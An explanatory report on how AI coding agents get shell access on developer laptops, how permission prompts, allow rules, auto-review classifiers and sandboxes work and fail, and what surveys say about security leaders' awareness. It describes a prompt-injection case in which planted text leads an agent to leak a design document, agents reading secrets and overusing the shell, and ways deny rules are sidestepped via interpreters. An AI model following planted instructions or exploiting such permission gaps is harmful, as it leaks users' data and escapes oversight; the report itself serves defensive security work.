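# Why enterprise security teams often underestimate the shell access of AI coding agents on developer machines

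## What a coding agent can do on a developer's laptop

An AI coding agent is a system that plans and carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. The best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor, and GitHub Copilot. All four can work on a developer's laptop or workstation, which usually holds both source code and credentials, and they have shell access there. A shell is the program behind a terminal window that runs typed commands. An agent with shell access can run any command that the logged-in user could type.

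Programmers want coding agents to have shell access because much of programming consists of running shell commands to test code, install libraries and search files. For a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security, that access puts a new kind of program inside the company with an employee's rights. Judging whether CISOs underestimate it requires knowing how it works, particularly whose account a command runs under and who, if anyone, reviews the command beforehand.

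### From autocomplete to agents

The first widely used AI programming tools could not run anything. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, and for about two years such tools worked as autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines for the programmer to accept or ignore. With the chat assistants that arrived from late 2022, programmers did a lot of copying and pasting. In both cases, a bad suggestion had no effect until a person ran it.

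In 2025, AI coding tools began to run commands themselves. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February, the same month GitHub added an agent mode to Copilot, and OpenAI released a version of Codex for the terminal in April. These tools could run tests, read the errors, change the code and try again. Since then, their makers have been reducing the need for a person to approve each step. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering its "Ask Every Time" setting to new users in May 2026, though they can get the same effect by leaving the list of pre-approved commands empty. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most of its plans would no longer ask before each action.

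Anthropic names Adobe, the robotics company Nuro and the payroll company Gusto among the companies that run Claude Code this way as standard, and says Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose these customers for an announcement, so they show that such deployments exist, not how common they are. It also reports that developers at business customers who use the new mode ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes), though this may be because keen developers are the ones who switch it on. Still, a figure like that explains why a security team that wants to slow adoption will meet resistance.

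### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts an agent and types "fix the failing test". A client and a model share the work. The client is an ordinary program on the laptop. The model, whose output determines the next step, usually runs in a data centre. It only takes in and produces text, so it cannot touch the laptop.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a mostly Microsoft team, describes how the client and the model work together in a loop. The client sends the model the whole conversation. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the client carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The shell is one of these tools, and it accepts any command as a string of text.

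On the first pass, the model might return a request to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests, but nothing has run on the laptop yet.

The client now compares the command with its permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has three kinds. A deny rule blocks a command, an ask rule makes the client ask the user first, and an allow rule is a saved setting that lets the agent run a kind of command without asking again. The client checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. The client, not the model, enforces these rules. A line in the project's notes such as "never delete the database" may influence what the model proposes, but it does not affect what the client will run.

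If no rule decides whether the command can run and the session is in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer for permission before running it. This permission prompt shows the text `npm test`, a short description ("Run the test suite") and up to four choices. The developer can refuse, approve this one run, approve it and let a second AI model review later commands (auto mode), or approve it along with every future command that fits the pattern `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text that follows. Approving the pattern writes an allow rule into a settings file, and the rule then applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository, the folder that contains the project's code and its history.

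If the developer approves the command, the client passes it to a shell, and the operating system runs it as a process under the developer's account. The developer approves only a short line of text, such as `npm test`, but that command runs whatever script the project defines under that name, and the script can start other programs. Kim and colleagues write that a single use of the shell tool may involve many file and network operations, and that even a simple-looking command may have unpredictable effects.

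The client receives the output, here an error message from the failing test, and passes it to the model. The model then issues requests to read a source file, make an edit and run `npm test` again. The loop stops when a reply contains no further request. Anthropic estimates that a developer who answers every permission prompt may approve or reject dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

Security teams can easily miss that whatever a command prints becomes part of the agent's conversation, which is sent to the company that runs the model. If the agent displays a file of passwords while looking for the cause of an error, those passwords leave the laptop with no attacker involved.

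### What the developer's account can reach

Operating systems grant access mostly by account. When a program opens a file, the system checks which user the program belongs to, and it makes no difference whether that user typed the command or an agent did. The OpenAI engineer David Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (2026), puts it plainly: by default Codex runs with a real user's permissions, so "it can do everything the user can do". On a working programmer's laptop that usually takes in:

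- the source code of every project copied to the machine, including those the agent is not working on
- `.env` files, plain-text files in which projects keep passwords and keys for the services they use
- SSH keys, small files that log the developer in to servers and code-hosting sites
- access tokens for cloud accounts and for package registries, the online libraries from which other people's software installs its components
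- the browser's stored sessions, which keep the developer signed in to web applications
- internal servers that answer the laptop because it is on the company network

Some of the data an agent can reach has a second layer of protection. macOS prompts the user before a program opens certain folders or stored passwords, and a careful developer puts a passphrase on an SSH key. Much of the rest sits in ordinary files without that protection. OpenAI's *Permissions* uses `.env` files and the folder that holds SSH keys as examples of things an agent should not read.

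Security researchers call this kind of inherited power ambient authority, meaning rights that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted them for the task. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested some of its consequences with a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent accessed secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs when nothing had removed them beforehand. In another scenario, it used the shell in four of ten runs even though plain file-reading and file-writing tools would have been enough. Goel was writing about agents in the cloud, and ten runs of a scenario designed to expose a risk are weak evidence of how often it occurs. But the same mechanism applies on laptops, and a laptop may well hold more for an agent to find than a container built for one job.

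A coding agent runs with the user's rights, which are not the same as administrator rights. An ordinary account cannot change system files or read other people's folders, and normally cannot switch off the company's security software. Agents do not bypass these limits by themselves. On Windows, for instance, OpenAI tells users who need Codex to run commands with elevated permissions to start the Codex app as an administrator.

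Running an agent without administrator rights gives limited protection. Many developers are local administrators of their machines because they install tools all the time, and they can grant those rights with a password or a confirmation box. Nothing in the list above needs administrator rights anyway. An organisation that has removed them from its developers has protected the operating system, but the source code and the tokens are as reachable as before.

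### Added tools and planted text

Developers can also give agents abilities beyond the shell by adding MCP servers or skills. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It might let the agent query a database or read the company's bug reports. A skill is an installable file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular task. Developers can often add either in about a minute, and each brings in code or text written by someone else, often both.

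The user's request, the project's files and the output of every command all end up in one conversation, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in material the agent will read so that the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, classes injection through web pages or documents as the work of an outsider with no direct contact with the agent. It lists unauthorised code execution and tampering with the project as the main dangers for coding agents.

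*FLOWSH* describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to compare a confidential project with published research. One of the published papers contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and sends the project's design document to an attacker's server. The user approves every command because the prompts show the commands but not the leak. None of these steps requires a flaw in the operating system or the agent's client. An agent can also do harm without an attacker. The *FLOWSH* paper lists model mistakes and pressure to complete the task as causes of overwritten files and leaked data.

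### Prompts, automatic review and sandboxes

Permission prompts are the oldest safeguard, but they cover less than their name suggests. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, even in Manual mode Claude Code can read and search files without approval. It can also run a fixed set of read-only shell commands without asking, such as `cat`, which prints a file. An optional setting adds a check for files outside the project. The prompts mainly cover other commands and changes to files.

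Allow rules further reduce the number of approval prompts. A rule can be as narrow as one exact command or as wide as every command that begins with `git`, and developers' settings files contain many wide ones. Anthropic says that deny rules match the text of a command in the form the agent usually writes it, so they are not a security boundary around the program that the command starts. Organisations that want more than text matching can install a hook, a program that the agent's client calls at set points, such as before a shell command, to log or block the action.

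An auto-approve mode lets the agent act without permission prompts. There are two kinds. In the first, the agent's actions run without any review. Claude Code calls this "bypass permissions", Codex "full access", Cursor "Run Everything" and Copilot "Allow all", while programmers call it "yolo mode". In the second, which Claude Code calls "auto mode", a classifier (a second AI model) judges the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

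Anthropic justifies the classifier by arguing that people do not read the prompts, 97% of which its users approve. It also hired 1,053 paid testers for a staged coding job and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Only 143 testers (14%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, which probably made them more careless than an employee with live credentials would be, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend. The gap is large even with a generous allowance for these biases, but the classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine.

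A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, without relying on anyone's judgement of a command. Wiesen explains that each Codex command runs with reduced permissions, and every program it starts inherits the same limits. macOS and Linux have built-in tools for this. Windows did not, so until OpenAI built its own sandbox, Codex users there had to either approve nearly every command or let them all run without approval. The first prototype blocked network traffic only by changing settings that programs could ignore, which Wiesen considered too weak. The final design runs the agent's commands under separate Windows accounts and uses firewall rules to cut one of those accounts off from the network.

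Sandboxes have gaps that a security team could easily overlook. Codex's default sandbox restricts writes and network access, but commands inside it can still read files almost anywhere on the machine. Cursor's default sandbox allows the same reading, and Cursor did not add a mode that asks before the agent reads outside the project until October 2026. Sandboxes also usually cover only shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox covers those commands and the processes they start, and OpenAI states that MCP servers fall under separate controls. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, Copilot's sandbox can be configured to include MCP servers.

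### What each product does out of the box

The four products have quite different defaults for local sessions. The table lists those defaults for the second half of 2026, taken from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, Cursor's page on run modes, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* for Copilot in VS Code.

| Product | Starting mode | Shell commands that run without asking the user | Sandbox for shell commands | Source |
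|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Read-only commands and those the classifier passes | Optional; the user or the organisation turns it on | Anthropic |
| Codex | Ask at the sandbox boundary | Those that stay within the project folder and off the network | On, with the network closed | OpenAI |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Pre-approved commands, sandboxed commands and those the classifier passes | On where the command can work inside it; the network is open to a built-in list of developer sites | Cursor |
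| Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | Common read-only commands | In preview; the user can switch it per session | Microsoft |

Each row has exceptions. Claude Code starts in Manual mode when a script launches it, when the chosen model does not support auto mode, or when an organisation has Anthropic's configuration for US health-data rules. Codex recommends read-only access in a folder without version control. Copilot sessions that work on a separate copy of the code always use Allow all, although Copilot looks the most cautious of the four. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says that Copilot's sandbox, when on, allows outbound network access by default. Codex's sandbox blocks it by default.

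The defaults also change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic described auto mode as a research preview, and a new Claude Code session asked the user before running most shell commands. By November, auto mode was the default on every plan for version 2.1.283 or later. If a security team reviewed the product in spring and approved it because of those prompts, a routine update has since replaced the default it relied on.

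Organisations can make this choice for developers through managed settings, which developers' own settings cannot override. Claude Code administrators can use them to switch off auto mode or bypass mode. Copilot got an equivalent for its terminal version and VS Code only in June 2026, when GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that stops developers from skipping the prompts. GitHub called it the first governance capability in that configuration. Most companies also have endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records and blocks suspicious behaviour on computers. EDR works independently of the agent's settings, but it has difficulty telling the agent's commands from the developer's, because they run under the developer's name and many are commands the developer might have typed.

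## What security leaders say they know: the surveys

As of December 2026, no published survey appears to have asked security leaders whether coding agents can run shell commands on their developers' machines. Several companies and research groups have asked them related questions about how well they can see AI tools at work, which systems those tools can change, and how they enforce their own rules. The answers are the most direct evidence of what security leaders believe, but they concern visibility and write access (the right to change what a system holds), not shell access.

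An agent with shell access on a developer's laptop can usually change the company's code through the developer's login. An agent can also have write access without a shell on anyone's laptop, for example if the company lets it propose code changes from a data centre. So if a company's programmers run Claude Code or Codex but its CISO says no AI tool can write to the code, the CISO has probably missed something. Even a CISO who says AI tools can write to the code may not know about shell access on laptops.

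Beyond Identity, which sells login and device security, came closest to asking directly about shell access. Its webinar, *What 50 CISOs Told Us*, presented answers from CISOs who worked mainly at software and financial companies. Asked which environments AI tools could access, 75% named source code, but that may mean only read access, and 50 people are a small sample. The webinar ended with a demonstration of a product that stopped Claude from using the shell to list the files in a folder. Beyond Identity evidently knew about shell access, but none of the survey results it presented covered it.

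### Two answers about write access

The clearest sign that security staff may misjudge agents' access comes from two surveys that gave similar answer options to different kinds of people. Cybersecurity Insiders, a research publisher, surveyed 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals in early 2026 for its *AI Risk and Readiness Report*, published that April with support from Netskope, which sells network and cloud security. The survey asked, "Which internal systems do your AI tools/agents have write access to?", and respondents could choose several. Only 25% chose code repositories, while 29% chose "None (read-only access)".

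LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering managers, got nearly the opposite result. It surveyed 591 engineering leaders for *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026) and released the write-access answers early in *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (2026). Of those surveyed, 81% said their AI tools or agents could write to code repositories, and 7% said their agents had read-only access. The article doesn't include the exact question, so a difference in phrasing may account for some of the gap.

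| What AI tools or agents can write to | Security and IT staff (Cybersecurity Insiders) | Engineering leaders (LeadDev) |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | 25% | 81% |
| Collaboration and productivity tools | 53% | 60% |
| Email | 40% | About a third |
| Cloud infrastructure | 13% | More than a quarter |
| Nothing (read-only) | 29% | 7% |

Security staff and engineering leaders roughly agree about email and collaboration tools, though security staff name email slightly more often. Engineering leaders name code more often by 56 points, and cloud infrastructure about twice as often. Security staff's answers are therefore low for the systems that programmers work with, but they do not seem to think that AI tools have little access in general.

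The format of the question may have lowered them further. Cybersecurity Insiders shows no "don't know" option for it, although several other questions in the survey had one. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said they had no visibility into what agents do. These respondents had to guess or leave the box for code repositories empty, so an empty box could mean either "no" or "don't know".

### Could the samples explain the gap?

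Both groups may be right about their own organisations. Engineering managers who read LeadDev work at organisations that write software. Fewer than a quarter of the Cybersecurity Insiders respondents worked at technology companies, and only 6% worked in DevOps departments, which build and release software. A hospital or retailer with few programmers may have no coding agent to report.

LeadDev's sample also leans heavily towards adopters of coding agents. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, reports that 78% in the same survey had adopted Claude Code.

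This explanation could account for all of the gap or only part of it, depending on the mix of organisations in the security sample. Suppose that some of the security respondents work at organisations like those in LeadDev's survey, where 81% give AI tools write access to code, and the rest work at organisations that give none. If the first group makes up 31% of the sample, correct answers would produce the 25% that Cybersecurity Insiders found, and nobody would have underestimated the access. If it makes up half, correct answers would come to about 41%, and security staff would have missed nearly four in ten of the organisations that give write access.

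Some evidence supports the lower share. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, 34% of organisations reported using AI agents in engineering. A third of the Cybersecurity Insiders respondents said their organisation had agentic AI in limited or full production. And the CISOs in Beyond Identity's small sample, who came mainly from software and finance, often reported that AI could access source code. But all these figures depend on what respondents know, and security staff who have not noticed that programmers run agents will undercount the agents in engineering too.

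Company size is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's awareness, and it suggests the opposite. About 71% of the Cybersecurity Insiders respondents worked at organisations with 2,500 or more employees. Most companies of that size employ programmers, even those that sell groceries or insurance. The question also covered the whole organisation, so a single team with a coding agent would have justified a yes.

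Nearly everyone who writes software uses AI tools. Black Duck (2026), which sells software for finding security flaws in code, surveyed 831 engineers and DevOps staff in March and found that 97% used AI coding assistants. GitKraken's *The State of AI In Engineering* (2026), a survey of 554 developers and engineering leaders among the company's customers and users, found that 96.4% of teams had adopted AI. Not every assistant is an agent, and only about two in three GitKraken respondents ran agents at least sometimes. Even so, it is hard to believe that fewer than a third of these mostly large organisations had even one coding agent that could change code.

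The contrast in read-only answers is much weaker. Cybersecurity Insiders found that 73% of organisations had deployed AI tools, so 27% had not. If those 27% answered "None", they would account for nearly all of the 29%, and almost every organisation with AI tools would have given them write access to something, which would match LeadDev's result. Excluding organisations without AI tools raises the figure for code repositories only from 25% to about 34%, still far below 81%.

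Timing explains some of the rest. In LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2025*, 31% of 883 respondents had adopted AI developer tools widely. A year later the figure was 70%. Adoption grew so fast that results published in August would be higher than those collected early in the year, even if the same people had taken part.

The two groups may also understand "write access" differently. A security analyst may think of a permission the company has granted to an AI product, such as a connection to its GitHub account. An engineering manager may think of Claude Code editing files on a laptop and uploading them under the developer's login. Both could answer honestly about the same company and still disagree, because only the manager would count the rights an agent inherits from its user. If this explains much of the gap, security staff are overlooking the kind of access that a shell provides.

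The differences in sample and date probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it. The comparison is reasonable evidence that some security staff underestimate what coding agents can change. It cannot show how many do, because nobody put the question to both the security team and the engineers at the same company.

Engineering leaders may have a similar blind spot. Just under a quarter of LeadDev's respondents said that agents use the same credentials and access controls as human developers. Yet agents on laptops normally do, and more than three quarters of the respondents' organisations had adopted Claude Code. The true share must be much higher than a quarter, unless some respondents had agents on company servers in mind.

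### How much security teams can see

Surveys of visibility give very different results. According to Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026), 90% of enterprises said they had visibility into their AI footprint. The Purple Book Community, a network of security leaders, surveyed more than 650 senior cybersecurity leaders in North America and Europe with ArmorCode, which sells software for managing security flaws. Cybersecurity Insiders found that 6% of organisations had complete visibility.

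Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) falls in between. Okta, which sells login and identity software, worked with the research firm Apprize360 Intelligence to survey 306 CISOs and other security executives in six countries, and they finished collecting the data in June. The results are easier to understand when ordered by how much a respondent had to see to be counted.

| What the respondent claims | Share | Survey |
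|---|---|---|
| Has visibility into the organisation's AI footprint | 90% | Purple Book Community |
| Sees at least the network traffic to AI services | 86% | Cybersecurity Insiders |
| Sees at least the use of managed AI applications | 51% | Cybersecurity Insiders |
| Knows where the organisation's agents are | 47% | Okta |
| Sees all AI activity, including prompts, uploads, API calls and MCP traffic | 6% | Cybersecurity Insiders |

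The 86% combines every level of visibility above "zero" in the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, and it is close to the Purple Book Community's 90%. The two surveys may well describe much the same situation, with "visibility" meaning anything from a list of websites to a full record of activity. A list of websites is of little use for judging shell access, because it can show that a laptop contacted Anthropic but not which commands the agent then ran on the laptop. Even the definition of complete visibility, which covers prompts and MCP traffic, does not mention those commands.

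The Purple Book Community also found that 59% of enterprises had confirmed or suspected "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 49% claimed visibility and also reported shadow AI. Some of these teams are probably overconfident, but any that confirmed an unapproved tool have shown that their monitoring works. The published figure doesn't show how many teams only suspected shadow AI, and so admitted to a gap, because it combines confirmed and suspected cases.

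Respondents to other surveys also commonly found agents that nobody had approved. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in April that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments. In its survey that covered agents in engineering, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect agent-specific threats.

Okta asked the question closest to shell access. It had executives rate the statement "I know what my agents can do", along with similar statements about where the agents are and what they can connect to. About 45% agreed that they knew what their agents could do. For each of the three statements, fewer than 30% agreed strongly. Okta interprets agreement with the first statement as confidence that the organisation can authorise an agent's individual actions. That differs from knowing what the agent could do without authorisation, so an executive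 could agree without ever having thought about the shell.

Okta's results also count against a simple claim that CISOs underestimate agents. Of the executives surveyed, 81% were concerned about excessive AI access, and the share was about the same among those who were fully confident they knew where their agents were. A CISO who admits to not knowing what agents can do, and worries about it, lacks information but does not hold a false belief. The 45% who say they know are more likely to underestimate agents, but Okta did not compare their answers with what agents on their networks could actually do.

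*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) analyses 536 responses from IT and security professionals for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The company Backslash Security sponsored the survey. In it, 63% of practitioners cited, as a governance challenge, a lack of visibility into where their organisations use AI models and what those models expose, up from 56% in 2025. That 63% may include people who can see most AI tools but consider the remainder a problem.

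Cycode's *AI is rewriting how software is built and secured* (2025) provides an older baseline for software development in particular. Cycode, which sells application security software, surveyed 400 security leaders and managers in the United States and Britain. It reported that 97% of organisations were using or testing AI coding assistants, while 19% had complete visibility into how their developers used AI. Security Boulevard's *Survey* (2025) presented the result as 81% who lacked visibility, which groups organisations that had partial visibility with those that had none. Cycode published the survey in November 2025, months before auto-approval became a common default, so it is weak evidence of what security leaders know now.

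### Leaders and the people who work for them

If security leaders misjudge what agents can do, their beliefs should differ from those of people closer to the tools. SANS looked for such a difference by asking a separate group of 57 CISOs and other senior security leaders some of the same questions it asked the practitioners. Half of the leaders said they had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners.

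Bromiley calls the 14-point difference "a real perception difference" because the questions had identical wording. That rules out wording as the cause, but not sampling error. With 57 leaders, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the real difference could be close to zero. The leaders also did not necessarily work at the same organisations as the practitioners, so a CISO at a bank with a formal programme and an analyst at a small company without one could give different answers and both be right.

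Bromiley also notes that 44% of the leaders said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI policy, and concludes that some of them also claimed to have a formal programme. But the two groups need not overlap, because the 50% who claimed a formal programme and this 44% add up to only 94%. The practitioners' answers to the same question add up to about 100%, which suggests that each person could choose only one answer.

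Some evidence from engineering supports the idea that people further from the work give more positive answers. In Black Duck's survey, 48% of top executives rated the quality of AI-generated code as excellent, but only 8% of technical contributors did. Those answers concern code quality, and executives may see the code only after their staff have corrected it, but the gap still shows how differently people at the top and bottom of an organisation can judge the same tool. One respondent to the SANS survey was more critical of leadership, describing the job as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

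### Rules on paper and controls on the laptop

A security leader can know about an agent's access and still have no way to limit it. Cybersecurity Insiders asked how organisations primarily enforce their AI security policies. The largest group, 31%, relied on employees to follow written rules. Another 23% blocked actions in real time at a network gateway, and 20% scanned for violations afterwards. Only 15% relied primarily on controls on the device itself, and 11% had no AI security policies or did not enforce them.

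Controls on the device matter most for shell access. A command that deletes files or reads a key runs on the laptop and may never cross the company's network, so a gateway is unlikely to stop it. But respondents were asked to name only their primary method, so some of the other 85% may also have useful controls on their laptops, such as EDR or managed settings.

Cybersecurity Insiders also asked whether organisations could prevent a risky AI action before it took effect, such as an agent deleting a repository. Only 9% said they could do so reliably, and 24% said they could prevent some actions. Another 35% would find out from the logs afterwards, and 32% had no visibility into agents' actions. Only 8% had policies governing MCP, the protocol developers use to add tools to their agents.

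Developers describe somewhat more oversight, though they answered a different question. In Black Duck's survey, 30% called their organisation's use of coding assistants "fully governed", meaning it formally approved, centrally managed and actively monitored the tools. Another 44% had approval policies but limited monitoring. Neither answer shows whether an approved agent may run any command, because a company can approve Claude Code and pay for it centrally while letting every developer choose its permissions.

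The engineering leaders LeadDev surveyed reported few controls specific to agents. Nearly a third had no formal policy for AI agents or other non-human users, and another quarter called their approach informal. Only 14% monitored agents for unusual behaviour, and 10% automatically withdrew access that an agent no longer needed. Yet 81% of the same respondents said their AI tools could write to code repositories, so most knew about the access but had neither of these controls.

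### What the sponsors sell

Nearly all of these surveys have a sponsor that sells a remedy for the problem they describe. Sponsorship affects which questions researchers ask and how they present the answers, though it does not make the numbers false. Okta, which sells identity management software, asked about agents' identities and permissions. The Cybersecurity Insiders report concludes that AI security requires controls that act on traffic in real time, which is what its sponsor, Netskope, sells.

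Sponsors also tend to make findings sound stronger when they repeat them. In Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), the 63% who cited a lack of visibility as a challenge become 63% who "cannot see where AI is running or what it can reach". The Cybersecurity Insiders report also makes its own findings sound stronger. It states that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after the event, but the figure falls to 67% without the 24% who said they could prevent some actions.

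A survey with a large total sample can still have few respondents from each country. Okta reports that only 12% of American CISOs feel fully aligned with their boards on AI risk, and that German CISOs are the most confident in their oversight of agents, but it surveyed only about 43 people in the United States and 26 in Germany. Cybersecurity Insiders gives a margin of error of 2.8 points. That margin covers only chance variation in the sample, so the results could be further off if people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it.

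Beyond Identity's webinar shows how vendors can use such findings in a sales pitch. After presenting the answers, the company's head of product suggested that security leaders ask their boards for money by first praising engineers' productivity with AI coding tools, then admitting that nobody knew which MCP servers and tools the engineers were using. Security leaders who have learned that admitting poor visibility helps them get funding have a reason to report it.

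These incentives favour answers that make security teams look unaware and worried. They give sponsors little reason to want a low figure for write access to code, so Netskope's support probably does not explain the 25%. LeadDev's 81% is more suspect. LeadDev produced its report with a commercial partner, which may be FusionAuth, a seller of login software. One of FusionAuth's directors comments in the report and spoke at *The real impact of AI on software engineering* (2026), a webinar that LeadDev labels as promoted partner content. A company that sells access controls benefits when agents appear to have a lot of access. But a sponsor's influence is very unlikely to explain a 56-point gap between the surveys on code when their figures for email and collaboration tools are so close.

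## What developers' settings files permit

Settings files show what developers have allowed agents to do, unlike surveys, which record what people believe about agents' access. Claude Code saves many of a developer's permission choices in `settings.local.json` inside the project folder. Developers normally leave this file out of the code they publish, but thousands have uploaded it to GitHub, where anyone can read it.

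UpGuard (2026), which sells software for monitoring security risks, collected 18,470 settings files from public repositories. It published its results in January, when Claude Code still asked by default before running most shell commands, so each allow rule meant that the developer had turned off a prompt.

| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete files (`rm`) | 22.2% |
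| Exchange data with any web address (`curl`) | 21.3% |
| Upload code to a shared repository (`git push`) | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program through Node.js | 14.4% |
| Open a shell (`bash`) | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files had any deny rule. Some developers may still have worked under deny rules in managed settings, which do not appear in these files. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found permission limits in fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub. This finding adds little because Madatha calls the program that read the files fragile, and many of the files contain written instructions for the agent, while Claude Code keeps its permission rules elsewhere.

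### Why 2.6% understates shell access

The 2.6% figure includes only files that let the agent start the `bash` shell by name. Python and Node.js are interpreters, programs that run code written in a particular language, and that code can delete files, contact websites or start any other program, including a shell. The agent can write this code itself and run it immediately. Permission to run any Python program therefore lets the agent do almost anything the developer's account can do.

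UpGuard gives no combined figure for files that allow Python, Node.js or `bash`, but its separate figures put the share between 14.5%, if the three rules overlap as much as possible, and 31.5%, if no file contains more than one. Relying on the 2.6% figure alone would therefore understate the share of files granting something close to full shell access by a factor of roughly six to twelve.

UpGuard also warns about `find`, a file-searching command that 29.0% of the files allowed, because one of its options runs other commands. That figure should not count towards shell access in current versions of Claude Code because, according to Anthropic, a general allow rule for `find` does not cover the options that run commands or delete files. In Manual mode, Claude Code still requires approval for those. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) made the same mistake in *Scanning the Harness*, a study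 for the software company Red Hat, and removed 62 findings when they noticed it.

Kapner and colleagues examined 2,660 public repositories with agent components and found broad permission to run code in 2.5% of them. Most of those repositories had no settings file or hook. Among the 533 that did, the share was 12.6%, which is close to UpGuard's lower limit. The 12.6% figure is the fairer comparison because UpGuard collected only repositories with a permissions file.

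Anthropic has published figures on users, which are more useful than counts of files. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created an allow rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had interpreter rules that Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice". Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of users with a rule, so the share of all users who had granted something close to full shell access could be 48% or about 24%. In either case, counting only the rules that explicitly allow any shell command would miss most of these users.

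Anthropic published these figures, too, to argue for auto mode, in which Claude Code ignores saved rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that these include rules for blanket shell access, interpreters and package managers' run commands, and that any such list will be incomplete. Rules for `rm`, `curl` and `git push` are not on the list, so they apparently still let a command run without review by auto mode's classifier. The ignored rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the developer leaves auto mode.

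### One settings file, line by line

The file below is an invented example that combines common kinds of allow rule with one deny rule. `Bash` is Claude Code's name for the agent's shell tool.

| Line in the file | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow `Bash(npm test *)` | The agent can run whatever script the project defines as its tests, with any options. |
| Allow `Bash(git push *)` | It can upload saved changes to the shared repository, including the main version of the code if the server accepts them. |
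| Allow `Bash(curl *)` | It can download from any web address and send data there. |
| Allow `Bash(rm *)` | It can delete files and folders that the developer could delete. |
| Allow `Bash(python3 *)` | It can run any Python program, including one it has just written. |
| Allow `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` | It can read pages on github.com, where anyone can post text. |
| Allow `mcp__puppeteer__*` | It can use every tool of an MCP server named "puppeteer", which here controls a web browser. |
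| Deny `Read(./.env)` | Its file-reading tools cannot open the file in which the project keeps passwords. |

The Python line matters more than the others. Removing the lines for `rm` and `curl` but leaving that one would change little, because a Python program can also delete files and contact websites. The Python line also weakens the deny rule. According to Anthropic, a rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not a script that opens the file. Anthropic recommends a sandbox to stop all programs from reading the file.

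Allow rules need to be read together with the sandbox settings. For example, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of agents as social science analysts, includes a Claude Code configuration meant to permit ordinary development work and block all web access. It allows every shell command, denies the download commands `curl` and `wget`, and turns on the sandbox. Many other programs can connect to the web, so the configuration relies mainly on the sandbox to block access. It also denies access to only one `.env` file, in the user's home folder, although projects usually keep theirs in their own folders. A count like UpGuard's would class this file among the most permissive, which would be accurate if the sandbox were off.

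### How approvals turn into broad rules

A developer can end up with a file like the invented example without opening it, by accepting the rules that permission prompts offer to save. Such a rule has to cover similar commands as well as identical ones, or the developer would still see almost every prompt. According to UpGuard, this can lead Claude Code to propose rules that cover `curl` with any web address or Python with any script.

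According to Anthropic, if Claude Code joins several commands into one line and the developer chooses not to be asked again, that one choice can save up to five permission rules. Permission to edit files lapses at the end of the session, but shell rules stay in the settings file until someone removes them, so a rule saved for one afternoon's work may still apply a year later.

Developers also pay less attention as prompts mount up. In Anthropic's staged test, paid testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Before the experiment on MCP tool permissions in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully.

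Reading a prompt carefully does not always help, because it may show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files.

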